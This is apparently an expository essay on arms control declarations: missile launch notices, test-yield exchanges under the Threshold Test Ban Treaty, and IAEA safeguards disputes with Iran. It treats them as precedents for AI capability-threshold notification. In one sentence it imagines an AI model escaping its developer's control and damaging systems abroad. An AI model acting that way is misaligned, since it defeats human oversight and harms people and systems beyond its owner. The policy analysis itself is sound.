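# Arms control declarations of capability developments as precedents for AI threshold notification

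## What states declare, and how this differs from reporting an accident

Several arms control agreements require governments to tell one another about missile launches, nuclear tests and biological laboratories even when nothing has gone wrong. A similar duty could require a government to tell others when an artificial intelligence (AI) system is about to reach, or has reached, an agreed level of ability. Such duties differ at almost every step from the duty to report an accident, though the two are easy to confuse.

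When a nuclear reactor releases radioactive material that may drift over a border, the government of the country where the reactor is located must notify the states in the material's path "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law text) requires the first message to give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. A fuller account must follow promptly, with the known or assumed cause, the make-up of the release, weather forecasts, radiation readings and the protective steps under way outside the plant. This information helps neighbouring states protect their populations. States adopted the convention five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's circular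 on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

By contrast, a US missile test in September 2023 went exactly to plan. The Air Force fired an unarmed Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile, roughly 4,200 miles from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. CBS News reported in *U.S. Air Force conducts test launch of unarmed Minuteman III ICBM* that, according to the launch base, the Air Force had scheduled the test years ahead and US officials had told the Russian government about it beforehand. Nobody in Russia needed protection from the missile, but Russian officers needed to know what it was because test missiles and armed ones look much the same to a distant sensor in the first minutes of flight.

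A declaration is any statement a state makes to other states about its own activities, facilities or holdings, whether once or at regular intervals. A notification is a declaration about one particular event, sent before or soon after it. The message to Moscow was a notification. The 1986 convention also uses the word "notify", so calling a message about a reactor leak an "accident notice" helps avoid confusion.

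States issue accident notices in response to harm, and other countries can usually detect harm that crosses a border without being told, as when their instruments pick up a radioactive cloud. A new missile or a larger warhead may leave no trace abroad until its owner tests it. Accident notices go to the IAEA and to the countries that the release may physically affect, while declarations about weapons go to rivals, who may be in no physical danger. Even the accident convention does not require states to report accidents in their most secret activities. Its list of covered facilities and activities runs from reactors and fuel plants to radioisotopes in spacecraft but does not include nuclear weapons. States "may notify" others of accidents outside the list.

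### What a routine notice is for

The most immediate purpose of a declaration is to prevent a misreading. In August 2026 the United States and forty other countries asked for at least 24 hours' warning of launches of long-range missiles and space rockets. Each notice would give the general class of the missile or rocket, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction of flight. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2026) summarises their reasoning that sharing this much information does not constrain military operations and lowers the risk of miscalculation.

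A Chinese test a month earlier had prompted the request. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, where it landed in what the state news agency called "designated waters". China had told several governments in advance, and the day before the test it had warned Japan's coast guard about space debris that might fall in Japan's economic zone. *China Test Fires Missile Into Pacific, Alarming Regional Powers* (Reuters, 2026) nevertheless quotes New Zealand's foreign minister complaining that the test came "within hours of informing us". *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reports that the US State Department asked China to commit to a "regularized notification arrangement" for such launches. China had done much of what safety at sea and in the air required, but its critics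 wanted notice that was early and detailed enough for a defence ministry to use.

That might not have satisfied them either. Australia confirmed that it had received notice and still called the launch destabilising, because it came amid a rapid Chinese military build-up whose purpose Australia could not see. The recipient of a launch notice can learn what is in the air, but a few hours' or a day's warning does little to explain why a state is building more missiles.

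Regular declarations help with that by giving rivals a baseline of what is normal for a given state. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, the main multilateral agreement on missile launches, states outline their missile policies each year and report how many missiles of each general class they launched the year before. A baseline can also describe physical conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share data on the geology of their nuclear test sites, because the same explosion produces different tremors in different rock, and foreign seismologists who do not know the rock will misjudge the size of the blast.

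Declarations also make later concealment riskier. Suppose a state notifies four launches in a year and reports four in its annual declaration, but another state's satellites recorded six. The second state can now point to a specific discrepancy, with dates, where before it had only a suspicion. States find such discrepancies using national technical means, which are their own satellites, seismometers and other instruments for watching other states. Without these or another independent source, a false declaration may go unchallenged for years. Even when a discrepancy is found, the declaring state does not have to explain it. The text of the Code, which SIPRI reprinted as *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), envisages only a voluntary mechanism for resolving questions about declarations.

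Diplomats call arrangements of this kind confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps that reduce suspicion by giving information, without limiting what a state may have or do. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that transparency that calms a competitor may also reveal weaknesses in one's own forces. This would help explain why launch notices contain so little detail. The "generic class" in a notice indicates roughly what sort of missile to expect, but not its accuracy, its payload or the purpose of the test.

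CNAS counts arms control as successful only when it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use. That test is reasonable for a ban but poor for a confidence-building measure, which could work perfectly without stopping any missile programme. Because declared programmes can continue, the Hague Code includes a clause saying that carrying out its measures "does not serve as justification for the programmes" that a state declares. A fairer test of a declaration is whether it gives recipients a more accurate picture and so helps them make fewer mistakes.

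### The three main regimes

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured in kilotons of TNT, and 150 kilotons is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974, but it did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, after the two sides had agreed how to verify compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) describes it as the first agreement by the two countries to share data on their nuclear testing programmes.

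The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974; University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy) has the strictest checks of the three regimes. Each side uses its national technical means and promises not to interfere with the other's. A later protocol lets each side inspect the site of the other's test if the planned yield is above 35 kilotons, and measure the explosion if it is above 50 kilotons. The yield that the testing state declares therefore determines which checks apply. Both states also give each other the exact boundaries of their test sites and may test weapons only inside them, so a weapon test anywhere else is a violation whatever its size.

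The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation dates from November 2002. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium counts 145 subscribing states, though some sources give slightly different totals. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not subscribed, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*. Subscribers make the annual declarations described above and send a pre-launch notification for each ballistic missile or space rocket. They also promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing and testing missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, but the Code sets no numerical limits.

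The Code is politically binding, which means that governments have promised to follow it but nobody can enforce it as treaty law. Peitl, in a 2016 presentation, called it "a political commitment by Subscribing States". The drafters chose this deliberately. During the 2002 negotiations, they renamed the draft's "obligations" as "general measures", according to NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*. NTI adds that the Code has no inspection system or sanctions. The accident convention is a treaty, and a dispute under it can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice unless a state has opted out. Most parties to the convention have therefore accepted firmer legal duties about reactor leaks than about missile launches.

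The third regime is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, which forbids its members, by now nearly every state, to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Annual declarations are not in the treaty text but rest on later decisions by the members' review conferences. *CBM Report Submissions*, a page of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), links to an overview of submissions that begins in 1987. Each year a state is supposed to submit a return, a set of forms on matters such as its high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The public can read a return only if the state consents, and no inspectorate checks the contents.

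Across the three agreements, checking gets weaker as membership grows. The two superpowers accepted inspectors at their test sites because each wanted to know the size of the other's warheads, whereas the two wide agreements rely on what governments choose to report and what other states can find out for themselves. CNAS argues more generally that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to cooperate. Three cases are too few to show that the number of members alone explains the pattern, and the activities covered also differ in how easily they can be detected, since a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away and laboratory work produces no such signal.

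### The counterpart for AI

An AI model is a computer program whose abilities come mostly from adjusting billions of internal values on large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer writes by hand. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially extends one. The size of a run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses (abbreviated FLOP). Developers know this number fairly well in advance because they have to plan for the chips and electricity.

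The finished model's abilities are harder to predict. Developers and outside testers measure them with capability evaluations, which often test for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a protected computer network. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which some duty or safeguard begins. An agreement might set one at the point where a model can carry out such a break-in from start to finish without human help.

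An AI threshold notification would be a notice from one government to another that an AI system is expected to cross a capability threshold, or has crossed one. It belongs with launch notices and yield declarations rather than accident notices, because a model can cross a threshold during routine testing without harming anyone. A government that reported only harm would have no reason to mention the crossing. An accident notice would be appropriate if a model escaped its developer's control and damaged systems abroad. Judging by its name, the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026 is closer to this second kind of notice.

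The comparison with missile launches is imperfect because AI capabilities are harder to observe. A launch has a time and a direction, and other states can watch it. Satellites may photograph the outside of a data centre, but they can't show what the model inside can do. The company that trained the model may discover a capability only through an evaluation, perhaps weeks after training ended, and its government can notify other states only after hearing from the company. Drafters would therefore have to decide whether the duty to notify should begin with an activity, such as a large training run, or with a result that shows a capability.

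States have made declarations under the older arms control regimes for decades, though some have filed late, failed to file or lied. That record may help show when a government would send an AI threshold notification, whether a rival would have grounds to believe it, and how the rival could use it.

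## What triggers the duty: an activity begun or a capability reached

A government decides to build a weapon or a weapons plant, contractors construct it, engineers test it, the test gives a result, and soldiers or operators put it into service. Each arms control regime ties the duty to declare to one or more of these stages. An earlier trigger gives other states more warning, but the declaring state then knows less about what it will end up with.

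The regimes use four kinds of trigger. An activity trigger applies when a state starts or plans a defined activity, such as a missile launch, regardless of the result. A facility or stock trigger applies when something exists, such as a high-containment laboratory or a store of enriched uranium. A planned-result trigger applies when a state intends to reach a specified level, such as a nuclear test yield above 50 kilotons. An achievement trigger applies only once a state has reached such a level.

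| Stage | What the state declares | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A new nuclear plant, under the IAEA's current rule | Activity |
| Construction | A new nuclear plant, under the IAEA's older rule | Activity |
| Construction | A new warship, when the builders lay its keel (naval treaties between the world wars) | Activity |
| Construction | The boundaries of a new nuclear test site (Threshold Test Ban Treaty) | Facility |
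| Before a test | A missile or rocket launch (Hague Code) | Activity |
| Before a test | The expected yield of a nuclear explosion (Threshold Test Ban Treaty) | Planned result |
| Before production | The highest enrichment that a uranium plant will produce (IAEA safeguards) | Planned result |
| Result | The enrichment of the uranium it has produced (IAEA safeguards) | Achievement |
| In service | Biological laboratories and defence programmes (Biological Weapons Convention) | Facility |

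Most of these duties arise before anyone knows the activity's result, and some never cover the result. The Hague Code's annual totals, in the text SIPRI reprinted, count launches, so a failed launch counts the same as a successful one.

### Why most regimes ask about activities and facilities

Outsiders can often check an activity or a building for themselves. Satellites can photograph a launch pad or a tunnel entrance, but they cannot measure a missile's accuracy or the enrichment of uranium inside a pipe.

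A duty triggered by an activity or facility also gives earlier notice than one triggered by a capability. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's protocol (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy), a state that wants a new test site must send its boundaries to the other side at least 12 months before the first planned test there. A rule based on test results would have provided its first information more than a year later. Declaring an activity usually reveals less than declaring a capability, as with launch notices that omit a missile's accuracy.

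These reasons fit missiles better than they fit the other cases. Governments agreed to declare biological laboratories even though they are hard to identify from outside. The two superpowers exchanged planned yields, which are revealing, because each wanted to learn about the other's warheads. Launch notices come before the flight but after years of work on the missile. States can therefore accept a trigger that outsiders cannot see, or one that reveals a good deal, if they get something they want in return.

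An activity also has a starting point that both sides can, in principle, date. Iran's long dispute with the IAEA shows how important that date is, and what happens when a state reaches a level it had not declared.

### The decision to build or the arrival of uranium

Iran has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons. Its safeguards agreement allows IAEA inspectors to check that it does not divert nuclear material to weapons. Iran submits its declarations to the IAEA rather than directly to other governments, but the IAEA reports to a board of member states.

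Much of the dispute concerns enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, most power reactors need no more than about 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is around 90%. Operators enrich uranium with centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders connected in groups called cascades.

Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to give the IAEA design information about a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", and Code 3.1 of the agreement's detailed rules sets the deadline. Under the original version, the information was due at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the IAEA's board changed the standard wording to make the information due as soon as a state decides to build a plant or authorises its construction, whichever comes first.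 Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003, but in March 2007 it wrote that it would go back to the original.

The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that Iran could not change the rule without the Agency's consent, so its failure to supply early design information was inconsistent with the detailed rules. But the legal adviser found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the Agency had accepted the 180-day deadline as satisfying the agreement's vague wording for about 22 years, and more than 60 states with little nuclear material still had no duty resembling the modified one. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, an opinion piece, treats the lapse as a safeguards violation because the modified rule was legally binding. Both reject Iran's right to revert on its own but differ over how serious the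 consequence is.

The later deadline also affected inspection. In April 2007 Iran argued that, since it had returned to the old rule, inspectors had no reason to visit a reactor at Arak that was still in early construction. The Legal Adviser was firmer on this point. He wrote that Code 3.1 governs when a state submits a design, not when inspectors may check it, and that refusing the visit was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself.

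In 2010, the UN Security Council also decided, in resolution 1929, that Iran must comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including through the modified Code 3.1 (IAEA, 2011). Even so, in a February 2021 letter, Iran listed the code among its "voluntary transparency measures" and announced that it would stop applying the code (quoted in IAEA, 2021).

### Fordow, September 2009

The difference between the two deadlines mattered when Iran disclosed an enrichment plant inside a protected site at Fordow, near Qom. On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it had decided to build a pilot plant to enrich uranium up to 5%. Four days later, the United States, the United Kingdom and France publicly revealed the plant, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*.

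Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October and found a plant in an advanced stage of construction, with room for 16 cascades and about 3,000 centrifuges. Pipes and cables were in place, but there were no centrifuges yet. The IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) that the layout matched the design information Iran had by then supplied.

Iran told the Agency that construction had started in the second half of 2007 and that the plant would begin operating in 2011. Its letter was early under the 180-day rule, which did not require notice until about the middle of 2010, but about two years late under the modified rule, even by Iran's own dates.

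The IAEA questioned those dates. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several member states also alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006, when Iran was still applying the modified rule. If Iran had decided to build the plant by then, its later return to the old deadline could not excuse its failure to declare the plant.

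Iran replied that it had prepared several protected centres in case of attack, and that its atomic energy organisation had received this one only in 2007. That account could fit the satellite photographs, which can show when digging began but not what the builders intended. Inspectors needed documents and witnesses controlled by Iran to establish when it had decided what the site was for, so the Agency asked for access to the project manager, the designers and the original engineering drawings.

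The delay gave IAEA inspectors less time to plan how they would monitor the plant and less reason to believe that Iran was not building others. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports that the agency's board passed a resolution on 27 November urging Iran to clarify the plant's purpose and history.

Iran's reason for building the plant also weakens the claim that declaring a facility reveals little. Iran said its main enrichment site at Natanz was under threat of military attack and it wanted a backup so that enrichment could continue after a strike. The location of a plant built for that purpose may be the most sensitive fact about it.

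### Notice of 60% enrichment, April 2021

Iran was much more open about raising its enrichment level. On 11 April 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the Natanz plant. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium up to 60%, according to AFP's *Iran tells UN agency it will start enriching uranium to 60%* (2021). Its 2015 nuclear deal with major powers had capped enrichment at 3.67%.

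The formal notice was an updated design questionnaire, the document in which a state describes a plant and how it will run. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with the same title, records that the notice gave the planned enrichment level and two ways of running the cascades to reach it. On 14 April inspectors saw preparations for one of the two methods. When they returned on 17 April, the IAEA reported, Iran had begun production by the other. The notice had described both, so the inspectors could recognise the method in use.

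The exact moment when Iran reached 60% is less clear. IRNA's *Iran Begins 60 Percent Uranium Enrichment* (2021) quotes the speaker of parliament announcing that it happened at 12:40 a.m. on 16 April. A day later Iran declared 55.3% to the inspectors, and the Agency's laboratory analysis agreed. Iran declared 59.6% for samples it took on 20 April, after another change in method. Environmental samples, which pick up microscopic traces of material, showed enrichment of up to 63% on 22 April, according to the IAEA.

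A treaty that required notice within 24 hours of reaching 60% would have needed to define which of these events counted. The notice of 13 April did not raise this problem because it concerned Iran's intention. It also gave inspectors a few days to prepare. They had less time in February 2010, when Iran first enriched uranium to almost 20%. On 9 February, the IAEA (2010) wrote to propose discussing a new inspection approach. Iran measured enrichment levels of up to 19.8% in the uranium it produced between that day and 11 February.

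The April announcement is an exception to the idea that states would rather declare activities than results. President Hassan Rouhani described 60% enrichment as a response to sabotage, which could only work if foreign governments heard about it. Iran therefore had a political reason to publicise an enrichment level, even though it had kept quiet about a plant that an enemy might bomb.

### The particles near 84%, January 2023

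In November 2022 Iran informed the IAEA that it would also produce uranium enriched to 60% at Fordow, a plant it had declared in 2009 for enrichment up to 5%. In its updated questionnaire, Iran explained how it would connect two cascades of advanced IR-6 centrifuges. The IAEA reminded Iran to declare any later change before making it.

On 16 January 2023, after inspectors had made an unannounced visit, Iran changed the connection between the two cascades without telling the Agency. At the next unannounced visit, on 21 January, inspectors found a configuration substantially different from the one Iran had declared. Within two days the Agency wrote to Iran that its failure to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with its safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Crisis Group records that the Agency also told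 member states that the change "undermines the Agency's ability to adjust the safeguards approach". The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called the Agency's report "incorrect".

A second finding was harder to interpret. On 22 January inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the plant draws off its product. Some particles contained up to 83.7% uranium-235, far above the declared 60%. Daily Maverick (2023) reported that such spikes can happen by accident but this one was relatively large. The overshoot in April 2021 had been only about three percentage points, and Iran had reported fluctuations during that period.

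Iran replied by letter on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred in November 2022, while it was starting up the process, or during a change of the cylinder that feeds uranium gas into the cascades. This is physically plausible because a cascade's enrichment level depends on how steadily gas flows through it. A small amount of gas can come out more enriched than intended while operators start the machines or swap a cylinder.

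To check this explanation, Agency inspectors took a sample on 26 February from the cylinder that had collected the plant's product since November, and found that its contents were still no more than 60% enriched. At meetings between 22 February and 19 March, Iran supplied further information and operating data, which the Agency compared with its own measurements. On 30 March the Agency told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with the explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. In May it reported that it had also seen no sign that Iran had collected material above 60%. It could not yet confirm that Iran had diverted no material from the plant, because it was still evaluating the annual physical count of the plant's uranium.

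A particle can preserve the highest enrichment level that a trace of gas reached, while a cylinder holds a mixture of everything the plant collected over weeks. A brief spike would leave highly enriched particles but barely change the mixture, and a short, deliberate experiment might do the same. The Agency's cautious wording fits this evidence, which could show that little or no highly enriched material had accumulated but could not by itself establish what the operators had intended.

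The undeclared connection was much easier to judge than the particles. Inspectors compared the pipes with the questionnaire, and the Agency sent its finding two days later. The particles took more than nine weeks to resolve, including laboratory work, and the finding was only that Iran's account was compatible with the data. This contrast is the best evidence in the Iranian record for activity triggers. Inspectors can check whether a state declared a change before making it, but they may need an explanation to interpret a measured level.

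### Research without nuclear material

Engineers can learn a lot about enrichment before they use any uranium, for instance by testing how an empty centrifuge spins. Ordinary safeguards focus on nuclear material and the plants that handle it, so much of this work would fall outside them. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which states may choose to accept, the duty to declare begins earlier, at the research stage.

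Under the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, a state must declare the location and a general description of nuclear fuel cycle research that involves no nuclear material. This duty covers research that the government funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf. For other research, including private work, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report projects on enrichment and a few other sensitive processes. Basic and theoretical science is exempt. The activity triggers the duty, because a state must declare a project whether or not it succeeds and does not have to hand over the findings.

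Iran's case shows that inspectors can confirm less without such declarations. In 2009 Iran stated that it had done no research on reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The IAEA could confirm this for only two facilities, because the Additional Protocol was not in operation in Iran. Iran later applied the protocol provisionally but stopped on 23 February 2021. The IAEA reported that for the next two years it received no updated declarations under the protocol and could not use its right to visit additional locations. Even when a state does declare its research, the declaration is hard to check, because a small workshop is far easier to overlook than an enrichment plant.

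### What each kind of trigger misses

Activity triggers catch many harmless projects. In December 2007 the IAEA asked Iran for the design of a nuclear power station at Darkhovin that Iranian officials had already announced. Modified Code 3.1 covered this plant just as it covered a hidden enrichment plant. Iran sent the information in September 2009, the day after its letter about Fordow, and described doing so as cooperation rather than a legal duty. Activity triggers can also miss progress within a familiar activity. The notices for a missile's first and tenth flights may look alike even if the missile has become much more accurate in between.

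A declaration triggered by a facility or stock is only as informative as the list it provides. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA was still expressing "increasing concern" over the lack of access early in 2026. In November, some 17 months after the declaration, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Other states could therefore do little with Iran's declaration.

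A gap in the record can also make later stock figures uncertain. In February 2021 Iran stopped declaring how many centrifuge parts it made, and in June 2022 the IAEA removed its cameras at Iran's request. The IAEA concluded that it would have to set a new baseline if Iran resumed full cooperation, and that it could not rule out much higher production in the meantime. Inspectors could not learn from a truthful declaration of present stocks whether Iran had moved some centrifuges elsewhere during the gap.

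A trigger based on planned results depends on a state's ability to predict what it will achieve and its honesty about what it wants. If Iran's account of the particles is correct, nobody had planned the spike, so no rule about planned levels could have produced advance notice. Plans also change, so the rule works only if the state updates its declaration before each change. The 5% enrichment level that Iran declared for Fordow in 2009 revealed little about the plant's use in 2022.

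An achievement trigger can cover surprises, but notice comes after the fact and someone has to measure the result. At Fordow, the inspectors' samples revealed the particles. Without inspectors, a state could delay the duty by not taking the measurement. An AI developer could do the same by choosing not to test a model for a dangerous skill.

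## Declaring nuclear test yields under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Seismometers around the world can readily detect a 150-kiloton nuclear explosion, so neither superpower could expect to hide a test of that size, but each could leave the other unsure of its yield. To check compliance with the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, each side had to estimate the yield from distant seismic signals, which required information that only the other side had.

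The two governments settled on 150 kilotons late, probably for reasons other than ease of measurement. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations left the number blank in the draft treaty for Nixon and Brezhnev to fill in at their summit. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the US arms control director had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could respond, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, and he raised the offer.

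Foreign seismologists could have monitored any of the three levels. Van der Vink and Paine think the 150-kiloton limit was chosen because it disrupted the US weapons programme least and removed a possible Soviet advantage. The Soviet Union could set off large explosions on the remote Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, whereas large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas. The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test bigger warheads. The United States used the time to test prototypes at roughly two to seven times the limit.

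### What the 1974 protocol required

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* on the same day as the treaty. It required each side to give the other:

- the boundaries of each test site, and of the geologically distinct testing areas inside it
- the geology of those areas, including the density and porosity of the rock, the speed of seismic waves through it, and the depth of the water table
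- the coordinates of each weapon test, after it had taken place
- the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two tests from each testing area, for calibration.

Calibration means correcting an instrument's readings using events of known size. The calibration tests had to be as close as possible to 150 kilotons and no smaller than 15. Neither side had to conduct a test solely for calibration, so a state that lacked a second suitable test in some area could send the data once it had one. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House fact sheet, explains that the test coordinates would help the other side match each explosion to the right geology.

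Apart from boundaries and geology, all of this concerned past tests. The protocol's text does not require the two states to announce explosions in advance, although Van der Vink and Paine write that it required both to announce every one.

The two sides were to exchange the boundaries, geology and calibration yields on the day they exchanged ratification documents, although each would let the other look at the data shortly before. Ratification took until December 1990. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban. In the 1980s some senators hesitated to approve it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. The calibration data would have improved those measurements, but the two sides did not have to exchange them until ratification. They exchanged the data in June 1988, before ratification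 but more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

### One magnitude, two yields

Seismologists begin with the P wave, usually the first wave to reach a station. They divide its largest swing by the length of one cycle, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, m. It is related to the yield in kilotons, Y, by the formula

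m = a + b log Y

where a and b are constants that seismologists work out from explosions of known yield. The United States had such data mainly for its own tests in Nevada and for French tests in the Sahara.

Murphy published the values a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 in 1981 for explosions below the water table in Nevada. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Ringdal and colleagues arrived at a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 in 1992. Suppose that stations abroad record a magnitude of 6.0:

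- With the Nevada values, log Y = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.57, so the yield is about 370 kilotons.
- With the Semipalatinsk values, log Y = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.07, so the yield is about 117 kilotons.

The same seismic magnitude can indicate either a lawful test or a gross violation, depending on where the explosion took place. A test at Semipalatinsk of exactly 150 kilotons, the treaty's limit, would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Applying the Nevada values to that magnitude would give an estimated yield of 467 kilotons.

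The difference comes from the rock far below the test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that Nevada lies above unusually hot and perhaps partly molten rock, which absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock below Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits seismic waves efficiently. American scientists had known about this kind of error since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

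US analysts allowed for the difference by subtracting a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes before they applied the Nevada formula. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an error of only 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third with Murphy's values, enough to make a 150-kiloton test look like a 200-kiloton one. Two Soviet tests with known yields near the limit would have let the analysts work out the right correction directly.

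The 1974 protocol gave neither side a way to check the calibration yields it received, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that many experts doubted their usefulness for this reason. If a state halved every yield it declared, the declared yields would still fit the seismic magnitudes, but with a higher value of the constant a. A rival who adopted that value would later estimate a 300-kiloton test at 150 kilotons.

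The lie would have been risky because scientists had other ways to estimate the effect of the rock. Some seismic waves travel along the surface and largely bypass the hot zone under Nevada. Researchers had compared these waves with P waves and found a difference of about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the American and Soviet sites. Halving all the declared yields would have shifted the apparent difference by more than 0.2, which other researchers would probably have noticed.

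Yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s have since allowed a further check. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a conference abstract, reports a remarkably good fit between those yields and the recorded magnitudes of tests at Semipalatinsk. Honest figures would produce such a fit, but so would figures that a state had all changed by the same factor.

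### How much is a "slight" breach?

Even a perfect measurement would not have settled every case, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly and a test planned at the limit may exceed it by accident. In October 1974 the US ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, reached an oral understanding with the Soviets that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. They would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. FAS's *TTBT* gives the full wording.

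Neither side defined "slight". In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Iklé (1976) called the understanding "too loose" and warned that it could make compliance hard to monitor. He headed the US arms control agency but had learned of the understanding only two months earlier. He wanted tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them.

In the memorandum *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft instructed Stoessel to confirm the terms without committing the United States to any permissible size of breach. He also stated that the United States would test at design yields up to 150 kilotons. If actual yields scatter evenly around the designers' prediction, about half of all tests planned at exactly 150 kilotons will exceed that limit. The United States therefore needed some tolerance for its own programme, but because it left the size of that tolerance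 open, it had no clear standard for judging Soviet tests.

### The American charges

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign nuclear tests began to report Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a bias correction. The panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

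The published formulas imply a full correction of about 0.4 magnitude units at 150 kilotons. With a correction of only 0.2, a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have looked like one of about 265 kilotons. The real error may have been different, since the government kept its values of a and b classified and later increased the correction several times.

From 1981 until 1990 the US executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Supporters of the accusations pointed out that several tests at Semipalatinsk had clearly larger magnitudes than 150-kiloton tests in Nevada. They added that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown after the treaty's first two years, which would mean cheating if the earlier ones had already been at the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported the sceptics' view that the treaty was basically unverifiable,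 because a 150-kiloton test could occasionally register as 300.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, reviewed the evidence in May 1988 and found that the argument from magnitudes depended on the choice of correction. In one set of calculations, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used a correction of 0.35 to estimate the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. From P waves alone, the estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Adding surface-wave data, which the researchers could use for two of the explosions, lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150.

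The growth in the largest explosions could also have innocent explanations. The Soviet Union might have moved its bigger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan, and testing at the Kazakh site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty.

The Office also found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Random measurement errors make such results expected, since about half of the readings for tests at exactly 150 kilotons will be higher. The Office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

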